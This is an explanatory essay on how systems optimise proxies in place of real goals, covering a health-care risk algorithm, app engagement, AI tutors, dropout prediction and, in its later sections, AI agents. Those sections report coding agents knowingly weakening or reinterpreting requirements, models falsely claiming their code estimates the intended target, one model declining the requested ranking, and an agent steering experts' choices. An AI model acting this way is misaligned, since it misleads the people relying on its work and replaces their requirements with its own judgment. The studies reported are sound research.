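| Anna | 4 | $12,000 | 1 | Joint 1 |
| Carl | 3 | $8,000 | 2 | 3 |
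| Beth | 4 | $6,000 | 3 | Joint 1 |

If the programme has two places, a model that predicts cost perfectly selects Anna and Carl. Beth misses out because she gets less care than the others, although she might need a nurse to coordinate her appointments.

### From 17.7% to 46.5%

Of the patients above the automatic threshold, 17.7% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated what that share would be if the score reflected illness equally well for Black and white patients. They repeatedly swapped a white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients on either side were equally healthy. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

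The 46.5% figure describes the people whom the hospital identified automatically, not everyone who enrolled. The simulation also used patients' recorded health from the year that the score was supposed to predict, information that no algorithm has in advance. The figure therefore indicates the size of the bias, but a better algorithm would probably not reach it.

The researchers trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data. They used the same method each time, left out race, and changed only the target. One target was avoidable cost, meaning spending on emergency visits and hospital stays, and another was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each algorithm.

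| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three algorithms was best at finding what its developers had trained it to find, but each also had some success with the other targets, and a team could have defended choosing any of them. Yet the share of Black patients almost doubled from the first algorithm to the last.

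### What the manufacturer did, and what has changed since

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The company and the researchers then kept the model and its inputs but changed the target to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They planned to build the improvement into a later version. The 84% comes from a test on existing data and does not show who got a place afterwards.

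In public, the manufacturer, Optum, thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", because hospitals were meant to use many kinds of information, above all the doctor's expertise, according to a 2019 news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Judging by the hospital's own records, that safeguard appears to have had little effect. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance, while picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

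New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. In 2024, a federal rule extended the ban on discrimination in health programmes to "patient care decision support tools". *SDOH Data as Health Care Data* explains that these include tools for assessing a patient's health, whether automated or not. Health providers had until 1 May 2025 to comply, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that changing priorities and a reorganisation had left enforcement unclear. A court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025. The rest remains in force, according to the US health department, HHS (2026).

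KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have moved away from tools that use a patient's race. That change would not have helped here, because the algorithm already excluded race and its bias came from predicting spending in place of illness.

Researchers have also developed ways to catch a bad target earlier. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) estimate how many records a model needs to learn the patterns in each of two groups of patients. If a label such as "high risk" picks out similar people in both groups, the two estimates should be close. With only 1,024 patients from this case, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 when total cost defined high risk, but did not differ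 significantly when chronic conditions defined it. Someone still has to think of testing the target, and in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) argue that ethics reviewers concentrate on matters like privacy, consent and fairness, and seldom ask directly whether the target represents what it is supposed to. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) says that health systems are adopting AI faster than the governance they need to detect such inequities.

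### Why more data can make the choice worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that adding inputs can make a model worse when its target is a biased proxy. A team that can't change its target might add inputs in the hope that they will help. Many data scientists already give a model everything they have, on the theory that it will use what is informative and ignore the rest.

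Suppose a model predicts costs for Anna, Beth and Carl using only the number of conditions each has. Patients with four conditions, like Anna and Beth, cost $9,000 on average, and patients with three, like Carl, cost $8,000, so Anna and Beth tie for first place and both get into the programme. The team then adds last year's spending, which was high for Anna and low for Beth. The model now predicts costs more accurately, at $12,000 for Anna, $8,000 for Carl and $6,000 for Beth, and Beth loses her place to Carl.

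The general result compares two models trained on the same proxy, one of which has an extra input. Their average squared errors in predicting the true outcome, such as illness, differ by:

error with the extra input − error without it = V − 2C

V is the variance that the extra input adds to the predictions for people who otherwise look the same to the model. C is the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome within the same group. The extra input reduces the error only if C is more than half of V. Anna and Beth are equally ill but get different new predictions, so C is zero for them and the error goes up.

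C can even be negative. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of a court that wants to predict crime but has only arrest records. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest, but they are more likely to be arrested again. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on offending, adding it makes the model better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime.

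They tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. Both their models predicted future cost. One used 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, however many places the programme had. It also selected more Black patients.

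However, more inputs generally help when a proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, so leaving out data isn't always better. A team also can't calculate C without some measure of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it for a small sample of people, which may be affordable even when measuring it for everyone is not.

### Is cost the right target for an insurer?

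An insurer could object that it never meant to measure illness. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers use cost as a proxy for need, while others want to find expensive patients to reduce the total bill. For an insurer setting its budget, total cost is the right target.

An insurer choosing patients for a care-management programme should want to predict avoidable cost rather than total cost, even if it cares only about money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programme is partly meant to save money, but it does so by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A patient who needs an expensive planned operation has a high total cost, but a nurse could prevent very little of it. In the comparison of targets, predicting avoidable cost identified more of the avoidable spending than predicting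 total cost did, and it also raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 14.1% to 21.0%.

The objection is stronger against going further and training the algorithm to predict illness. That version identified slightly less of the avoidable spending than versions trained on either cost measure, so here the insurer's interest and the patients' needs do conflict. An insurer that openly runs a programme to save money and picks patients accordingly has not committed a substitution failure, although its choice may still be unfair. But this algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs.

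### Neither cost nor illness is benefit

The programme may help some healthier patients more than the sickest ones. In another invented example, one patient has a 40% chance of going into hospital next year, which the programme would reduce to 38%. A second has a 20% chance, which it would reduce to 10%. A hospital that ranks patients by risk will choose the first, although the programme would reduce the second patient's risk by five times as many percentage points.

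*Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes benefit as the unobservable construct behind these algorithms. Developers assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most, and many also assume that the people with the greatest costs have the greatest needs. Measuring need by chronic conditions instead of cost removes the second assumption, but still assumes that the neediest people will benefit most. To test this, a hospital could allocate some places by lottery among eligible patients and compare outcomes for those who do and don't get one.

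Without such a comparison, nobody can say what the right share of Black patients would be. Judging by the laboratory results, though, many of the Black patients the algorithm passed over probably had a good deal to gain from closer attention, which can often improve high blood pressure and poorly controlled diabetes.

### Mental-health apps and the people who keep using them

For apps that treat depression or anxiety, researchers have data on both use and improvement. Developers worry a lot about use because most people soon stop. Thirty-day retention for popular mental-health apps can be as low as 3%, according to Linardon, Torous and colleagues (2025) in *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps*. They argue that it may be premature to invest heavily in raising engagement before establishing that engagement makes people better.

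Linardon and colleagues reviewed 28 studies based on randomised trials, 13 of which reported enough data to combine. Among people who had been given an app, the correlation between engagement and improvement in symptoms was 0.16. If both quantities are normally distributed, then in a random pair of users, the one who used the app more also improved more about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation fell to 0.11 when they added seven studies that had reported no significant link but given no figures, and counted each as zero.

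The choice of usage measure may matter. The correlation was 0.19 for the number of activities completed, such as exercises for changing negative thoughts, and 0.12 for the number of sessions. It was 0.11 for days of use, but this figure came from only two studies and was not statistically significant. Completing an exercise is closer to treatment than opening an app is, but the differences between the correlations are too small to rank the measures.

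Engagement therefore has some value as a proxy, and none of the studies found that heavier users did significantly worse on depression. But even the small correlation may overstate how much a developer could help people by keeping them in the app, since getting better may itself lead people to use it more. Linardon and colleagues call for trials that randomly assign people to different amounts of use. Retention also falls both when users recover and no longer need the app and when they give up on it.

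The people who stop using a health tool may be the ones who need the most help. *Posttraumatic Symptoms as Predictors of Engagement With a Mobile App* cites a review in which most of the relevant studies linked more severe symptoms, especially depression and fatigue, to lower engagement with digital treatments, although other findings are mixed. If that pattern holds, a developer could raise retention by attracting people with milder symptoms, without helping anyone more than before.

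## Education tools: activity and correct answers in place of learning

Like mental-health apps, learning apps record what people do on the screen, but the benefit has to show up later, in an exam or at work. Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does during practice, from learning, what they can still do afterwards without help. A pupil who has just watched a teacher solve an equation might get nine out of ten similar equations right, but only three out of ten a month later.

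Education software automatically records performance, with a time and a mark for every answer. But measuring learning requires testing students later, without help, which takes lesson time and the school's cooperation. An AI tutor makes correct answers even weaker evidence of learning, because the tutor may have produced them.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, reports that most teaching software works only from whether each answer was right and how long it took. Bayesian knowledge tracing, a popular method for estimating whether a pupil has mastered a skill, uses only right and wrong answers. In the programming course that Chung and colleagues ran, students rarely got a program right on the first try, often because of a syntax slip, so the method would have estimated that they never mastered any skill. The paper also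 cites evidence that people learn by struggling with problems they find hard, but software that counts right answers can easily record that struggle as failure.

### Mathematics classes with and without a chatbot

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues measured both performance and learning among nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions in the autumn term of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

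The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their textbook and notes. Others also had a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and much like ChatGPT. The rest had a version instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had given it the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

| Help during practice | Practice mark | Exam mark without help |
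|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Chatbot restricted to hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Each chatbot figure is the textbook group's average plus that chatbot's estimated effect. Relative to that average, the plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. The hint version more than doubled practice marks but made no detectable difference to exam marks.

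Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils were simply copying the plain GPT-4 chatbot's answers. When the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it answered correctly only 51% of the time. But they found no sign that its reasoning errors on a practice problem lowered marks on the matching exam problem, as those errors might have if pupils had learned bad methods from it. Its arithmetic errors also lowered practice marks about as much as its reasoning errors did, although anyone following the working should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily. If pupils were copying, today's more accurate models would raise practice marks further without making pupils learn any more.

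The pupils didn't notice the harm. Those with the plain chatbot rated their learning and exam performance about as highly as the textbook group did. Those with the hint version rated their exam performance higher than the textbook group rated its own, but they did no better. Pupils in both chatbot groups were also willing to give up more exam time for AI help than the textbook group was. A company that relied on pupils' opinions would have had no reason to change either product.

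Pupils sent more messages to the hint version than to the plain one and spent 13% longer on it. An A/B test of the two chatbots would therefore have favoured the hint version on time, messages and practice marks, and exam marks would have supported the same choice. Only the comparison with the textbook group showed that pupils learned no more with the hint version than without a chatbot.

The study took place at one school, and the exam came straight after practice, so even the exam marks don't measure what pupils remembered a month later.

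### Trials in which AI tutors helped

Later experiments are more encouraging. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) combined 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). That gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which covered 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers encouraged instructors in applied science and mathematics to design whatever AI tools they thought would help their students, and randomly chose which classes would start immediately and which would wait a term. Instructors built coaches that answered questions with further questions, tutors for exam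 practice, and simulated clients for students to interview. Most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer.

Scores on exams taken without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision, rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). There was no detectable change in course evaluations or in engagement records such as attendance, homework completion or time on the course website, so a university that judged the tools by those records would have concluded that they had no effect.

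The trial can't show which tools worked. An instructor who spends weeks thinking about where students get stuck may also teach better, so some of the gain might have come without any AI. Li and colleagues think the instructors' involvement was the main difference between their trial and earlier ones with worse results. That is plausible, but they didn't compare these tools with a standard chatbot in the same classes.

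Chung and colleagues tested the effect of adapting problem difficulty to each student. In a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei, all 770 students in the analysis had the same chatbot, which withheld answers until a student had made a real effort. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty based on a language model's estimate of how many serious attempts the student had made and how good their conversations with the chatbot were. This second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the first on a written exam without digital devices. The difference was 0.215 among beginners and almost zero among students who already knew some Python.

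Three shorter or smaller trials also had good results, though each needs some caution:

- Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, gave students an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Those with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched unrelated videos, and by about as much as those with human tutors. The students took the final test straight after the hour, and almost any GRE practice should beat unrelated videos.
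- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 standard deviations for British pupils who revised science with a tutor called Medly, compared with pupils who revised as usual. But 31% of the pupils missed the final test, and more of them were from the comparison group.
- The LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi ran a trial with 165 British pupils, described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Pupils who had help from LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, against 60.7% for those with human tutors alone.

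### Who does the work

The evidence does not show that a tutor should never give answers. In the Turkish experiment, withholding answers prevented the harm but produced no gains, while Contractor and Reyes found gains from ordinary ChatGPT with no restrictions.

Researchers gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though a gap that size could be chance (p = 0.068). Some of the early gain may come from cheating, because students with access to AI broke the rules more often on the first test, though nobody did on the second. When the researchers left out everyone who admitted to cheating,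 the early gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations.

The two experiments probably had different results because the students had different tasks. The Turkish pupils were practising, so working out the answer was the exercise, and a chatbot that supplied it left them with nothing to do. The American students were reading about something new, and over half of those with access to ChatGPT asked it to explain concepts, which gave them more to think about. Their logs fit this account. Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in better essays that day, but the advantage was gone when they wrote without AI a week later. Only a handful of students did this, though, and they chose to, so they may have been less interested from the start.

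Homework resembles the Turkish practice sessions. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university course on mathematical proof in which researchers randomly gave 75 students early access to AI help while 78 others waited. Students with early access scored 2.56 points higher on their homework. On the midterm, which everyone took without AI, they averaged 69.95 and the others 71.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A tool that improves only homework may still please a student who just wants the answer, but a company can't cite the homework scores as evidence of learning.

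A tutor can give an answer without harm if the student still has to do the thinking the exercise was meant to teach. A rule against giving answers is a rough way to ensure this, and it is easier to enforce in a mathematics app than in a general chatbot, which has no way to identify homework questions.

### Streaks, minutes and finished problems

Many learning apps encourage a daily streak, the number of days in a row that someone has completed a lesson. Others recommend a number of minutes a week. Both can help, since people who never practise don't learn. But a language learner can maintain a streak by spending two minutes a day on words they already know, and a team whose objective is longer streaks has a reason to keep that short, easy lesson available. A single count is also easy to explain to colleagues, unlike the combined measure of student engagement that product managers at one education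 company distrusted.

The trials suggest that different measures of activity can give opposite impressions of the same product. In Taipei, students with the adaptive sequence finished no more problems than the others, so a count of finished problems would not have shown their improvement. But they spent more time and made more attempts, and these increases statistically accounted for nearly all of their gain. Chung and colleagues warn that the link may not be causal, because nobody assigned students to work for longer. In the 19-university trial, exam scores rose without any detectable change in activity.

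AI also makes a finished problem weaker evidence of learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they built. A team that measured problems finished per hour would have seen this as progress. The paper also describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help improved people's work in mathematics and reading, but made them less persistent and less successful once they had to work without it.

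When few pupils reach a product's target for weekly minutes, the results of those who do can also mislead schools. Suppose a company recommends 30 minutes a week, one pupil in ten manages this and gains 0.3 standard deviations, and the rest gain nothing. The company can truthfully advertise a gain of 0.3 for pupils who use the product as recommended, but a school that buys it for everyone will get an average gain of 0.03. Even the 0.3 may overstate the product's effect, because pupils who keep to a schedule might have done better than their classmates anyway.

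Uneven use is common even when a tool is free and easy to access. In the proof course, 16 of the 75 students with early access never used the AI. Contractor and Reyes opened ChatGPT in a browser tab for each student who was allowed to use it, and about 30% of them ignored it. One instructor in the 19-university trial said "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once". Researchers running a randomised trial deal with this by counting every student who was offered the tool, whether or not they used it.

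### Predicting who will drop out of school

Schools also use software to decide which pupils need help. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which scored public middle school pupils on how likely they were to finish high school on time. It used more than 40 pieces of information, including test results, family income and race, and labelled each pupil low, moderate or high risk. The department advised schools to attend to the high-risk group first.

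*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes the score as a proxy for a pupil's need for help. In the records of about 215,000 pupils, the score predicted on-time graduation well. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. The AU-ROC was 0.80, above the work-ethic researcher's cut-off of 0.7.

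Researchers tested whether the warnings helped by comparing pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. These pupils were almost identical except for the label, so any difference in graduation rates was probably due to the label and the school's response to it. The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the system may have helped many pupils near the line or none. The comparison also can't show whether the system helped pupils far below the line, who were at the greatest risk.

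The effect is probably uncertain partly because a school can't tell from a risk score what to do. Two pupils could have the same score but need different help, for example if one was caring for a sick parent and the other couldn't read well. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department never prescribed how schools should act on the scores and did not systematically record what help pupils received. Without those records, nobody could tell whether schools had done nothing or had tried things that didn't work.

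The scores also ranked some pupils' risk incorrectly. A lower score meant a higher risk of dropping out, but white pupils with a score of about 0.35 and non-white pupils with a score of about 0.6 both graduated about 80% of the time. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached these white pupils before non-white pupils who were equally likely to drop out. The department had set up the system partly to help disadvantaged pupils.

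Perdomo and colleagues question whether schools needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of dropouts in Wisconsin, and among pupils at the same school, facts about the individual added little to the prediction. The researchers calculate that the state could have chosen pupils just as well using only information about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and average family income. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach would also be "much more actionable", since a state can send money or staff to a struggling school.

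Perdomo and colleagues' calculation assumes that help works equally well for every pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. A school-level list would also miss struggling pupils at successful schools, so teachers would have to notice them. The result also depends on how segregated Wisconsin is. The researchers think it may hold in similar states, such as Minnesota, but caution against applying it to places like New York City without further research.

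## AI agents that reinterpret the request

In most of the cases so far, people chose the objective that the software pursued, but AI agents make some of that choice themselves. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. A coding agent, for example, reads a description of the software someone wants, writes the code and tests it. If it departs from the description, the person may receive working software that does something they didn't ask for.

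### Good enough for the agent

Some departures are oversights, but in others the agent's written reasoning contains the right solution before it settles on a wrong one. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, call this specification satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's word for taking an option that is good enough. It has three conditions:

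1. The agent considers a choice that meets a stated requirement.
2. It commits to another choice that doesn't.
3. It accepts that choice for a reason that doesn't follow from the task description.

Unlike in specification gaming, the agent breaks the literal requirement, and it has no visible score to exploit.

One of Wang and Zhang's tasks involved cattrs, a code library that turns raw data into structured records. The agent had to add a command that repairs failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields". Suppose a record's name converts properly but its date of birth and phone number fail. If someone then supplies a correct date of birth and a different name, the command should repair the date and keep the original name.

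The agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, first planned to do that. But this plan would have lost the original error message for the phone number, which was still broken. Although nobody had asked the agent to keep the message, it switched to a design that did so by merging all the new data with the old, which could overwrite the name. In its reasoning, the agent called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of 69 tests.

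Wang and Zhang call this type an intended reinterpretation because the agent's choice would satisfy the requirement as the agent has reread it. They also describe three other types. In an invented example that illustrates them, a clinic asks for a program that texts every patient at least 24 hours before each appointment, in the patient's own language, and never between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m.

- With a narrowed scope, the agent ignores situations that it assumes won't arise. It might assume that nobody has two appointments on the same day, so the second one gets no reminder.
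- With a lowered standard, it settles for a weaker version of the requirement, such as texts in the clinic's two most common languages.
- With a perceived conflict, it weakens one requirement in favour of another. For an appointment at 7.30 a.m., it might decide that the two timing rules clash and send the text at 8 a.m. the day before, half an hour too late. A text the previous evening would have satisfied both rules.

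To find out how common these choices are, Wang and Zhang interrupted agents just before the agents wrote any code. They sent a message asking where the agent had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently. The message appeared to come from the people who had written the task and might revise it. The table shows how many choices two models reported over 113 long programming tasks.

| Type | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
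|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | 36 | 77 |
| Narrowed scope | 22 | 95 |
| Lowered standard | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict | 13 | 23 |
| Total | 90 | 227 |
| Tasks with at least one | 61 | 105 |

These reports describe what the agents planned to do, and some agents were still undecided, so not all of the plans would have become faults. Two other AI systems sorted the reports into types, and a human checked only the cases where the two systems disagreed.

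### Getting an agent to reconsider

Once they had collected the reports, Wang and Zhang told the agents that the task would not change after all. The agents had to list the alternatives to each choice, check them against the description and then finish the work. They reconsidered 316 of the 317 choices. In the cattrs task, the agent returned to repairing only the failed fields and found a way to keep the error message as well. Its code then passed all 69 tests.

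The overall gains were modest. The share of tasks completed rose from 44.3% to 50.2% with GPT-5.6-Luna, from 53.3% to 57.1% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 42.3% to 47.8% with Qwen3.8-27B. With GPT-5.6-Luna, most of the improvement came from the 61 tasks in which it had reported such a choice. DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate rose from 51.1% to 67.6% on tasks with one or two reported choices, but fell from 54.2% to 44.4% on the 36 tasks with three or more. Wang and Zhang suggest that reconsidering everything at once helps less when an agent has built its whole plan on such choices.

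Asking GPT-5.6-Luna to check its plan for mistakes barely improved its results. In single runs, it completed 43.4% of tasks with no check, 44.2% when asked to look for mistakes, and 49.6% with the full method. The full method completed only six more tasks than the request to look for mistakes, but Wang and Zhang's explanation is plausible. An agent that has already accepted a reason for its choice doesn't count the choice as a mistake, so it won't report it unless asked a different question.

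Even with the full method, the agents failed nearly half of these tasks. A program that passes every test only matches the description, which may not be what the person needs.

### A child's risk if nobody steps in

People now also use language models to help decide what a predictive system should predict. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Jennifer Zhang and Amanda Coston tested whether the models choose a target that suits the decision people have to make.

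One of Zhang and Coston's cases is a child-welfare hotline. When someone calls about a child, a worker either screens the case in, which leads to an investigation and perhaps services such as counselling, or screens it out. The worker needs to know how much danger the child would be in if nobody stepped in. The records don't include a measure of harm, so Zhang and Coston instead use re-referral, meaning another call about the same child within six months.

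The difficulty is that earlier workers' decisions affected what happened next. A child who got help may have had no further calls because of the help, and a model could learn from that record that similar children are safe. Zhang and Coston call this decision dependency, and define the quantities as follows:

- X is what the records contain about a child before the decision, such as age and earlier referrals.
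- T is 1 if the worker screened the case in and 0 if not.
- Y is 1 if the child was re-referred and 0 if not.
- Y(0) is what would have happened if the worker had screened the case out. Nobody can observe it for a child whose case was screened in.

The worker needs E[Y(0) | X], the risk for children with the same X if they are screened out. A model trained on all the records instead estimates E[Y | X], their risk under the mix of decisions past workers made.

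An invented example with two groups of children shows how far apart these can be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if screened out, E[Y(0) \| X] | 60% | 30% |
| Risk if screened in | 20% | 20% |
| Share screened in by past workers | 90% | 10% |
| Recorded re-referral rate, E[Y \| X] | 24% | 29% |

For group A, the recorded rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24%. A model trained on all the records would rank group B as higher risk, and a county that followed it would stop helping the children who had gained most from help. An accuracy test on the same records would not reveal the error, and a model that correctly estimated group A's risk without help at 60% would look badly wrong.

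The simplest remedy is to train the model only on children whose cases were screened out. This works under two main assumptions, which give

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

One assumption is that past workers screened out at least some children of every kind. The other, called conditional ignorability, is that among children with the same recorded information, the decision was unrelated to what would have happened without help. This second assumption is hard to satisfy. If workers screened in cases where the caller sounded frightened, and nobody recorded that, the children they screened out were safer than their records suggest, so the model will underestimate the risk.

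Zhang and Coston accepted two other remedies. The first gives more weight to screened-out children from groups that workers usually screened in, so that each one in group A counts ten times. The second trains the model on everyone, with the screening decision as an input, and sets that input to "screened out" for every prediction.

### What 11 models built

Zhang and Coston tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. Besides child welfare, they used a healthcare case and an employment case. The healthcare target was a patient's cost without a care-management programme, and the employment target was a jobseeker's earnings without a training programme. Cost is a poor proxy for illness, so a response in the healthcare case could handle past decisions correctly and still misdirect care.

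Every model answered each version of the request 30 times, giving 9,240 responses in total, including those for a second set of child-welfare records. The basic child-welfare request was for a model of re-referral to "inform future screening decisions". It came with ten sample records and a description of each column, including the fact that screened-in families were referred for services. Six other versions added guidance. Another language model judged the code without running it. In the main check, its verdicts on the target matched a researcher's for 104 of 105 responses from the newer models.

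The table shows the percentage of responses whose code aimed at the right target.

| Guidance added | Older models: child welfare | Older: healthcare | Older: employment | Newer models: child welfare | Newer: healthcare | Newer: employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 | 23 | 2 | 78 |
| Description of the setting | 51 | 57 | 51 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Description with the target mentioned | 56 | 67 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
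| Description with the target explained | 68 | 72 | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Formal target and assumption | 93 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Which records to train on | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Formal target, assumption and records | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The newer models almost always got the target right when given a plain description of the setting. But that description nearly gave the answer away. In the child-welfare case, it mentioned that screening a child in might protect the child and so change the outcome. Someone who writes that has already noticed the problem, or almost noticed it, so the people most at risk are those who don't know to mention it.

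The high score on the employment task without guidance may be partly due to memory. The data come from a job-training study famous among researchers who study cause and effect, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models' training data included discussions of it. Claude Fable 5.1 built the right target in all 30 employment responses but only 7 of 30 child-welfare responses. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in all 30 employment responses and 24 of 30 child-welfare responses.

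The models that failed here built the model of re-referral that was requested, even though it did not fit the purpose given in the same sentence as the request. The coding agents in Wang and Zhang's study, by contrast, departed from a requirement they should have followed. A human consultant might well have taken the county's request literally too, but a good consultant would have asked what the county meant to do with the score.

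### Naming the problem without fixing it

Many responses from the newer models explained decision dependency correctly but included code that did not account for it. Without guidance, this happened in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. One employment response trained its model on everyone's recorded earnings and then stated that it "does not estimate earnings without training", although the task required that estimate.

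Of the 86 child-welfare responses of this kind, 63 contained an explicit warning that the code did not estimate the intended risk. In healthcare, 25 of 60 did. These warnings are useful because an expert who reads one can ask for a different model. But the warning is in the text accompanying the code, so once the county runs the code, a hotline worker who sees a risk score on a screen will probably never see the warning.

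When the older models had a description of the setting, 8.1% of their responses included a misleading claim, nearly always that the code estimated the intended target when it didn't. The newer models made such claims in 2 of 1,350 responses. Responses with correct code often lacked necessary caveats about the assumptions on which the method depends. When the request specified which records to use, only 2.4% of the older models' responses with correct code, and 21.1% of the newer models', named any of these assumptions.

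In another 44 child-welfare responses, all but one from GPT-5.6-Sol, the model declined to rank individual children because of concerns about doing so. GPT-5.6-Sol instead offered code for group statistics, such as re-referral rates by screening decision. This also changes the task, but openly, so the person who asked can object.

### Whether experts catch the agent's choices

Zhang and Coston advise analysts to specify the target themselves and check the code. This advice assumes that people who work with an agent still make such choices independently. In *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes this as the usual assumption. A randomised trial reported by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026) suggests that it is often false.

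*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reports a study of 50 people experienced in estimating cause and effect from data. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse records from a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end an advisory programme for its farms. Participants had to make four choices, each with two defensible options: how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms to include, and whether to weight farms by how much they produce.

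For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Participants did not know this. The agent was instructed to argue honestly, not distort the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The productivity measure could be crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost. Suppose a farm harvests 100 tonnes from 20 hectares at a cost of $50,000. After taking the advice, it harvests 110 tonnes at a cost of $60,000. Yield per hectare has risen by 10%, but yield per dollar has fallen by about 8%. The better measure depends on what the farmers need, and statistical skill alone isn't enough to choose it.

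Participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the productivity measure, they did so 92% of the time, according to Zhang and Coston. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reported that participants who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other. But the agent usually spoke first, and in 39% of decisions the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

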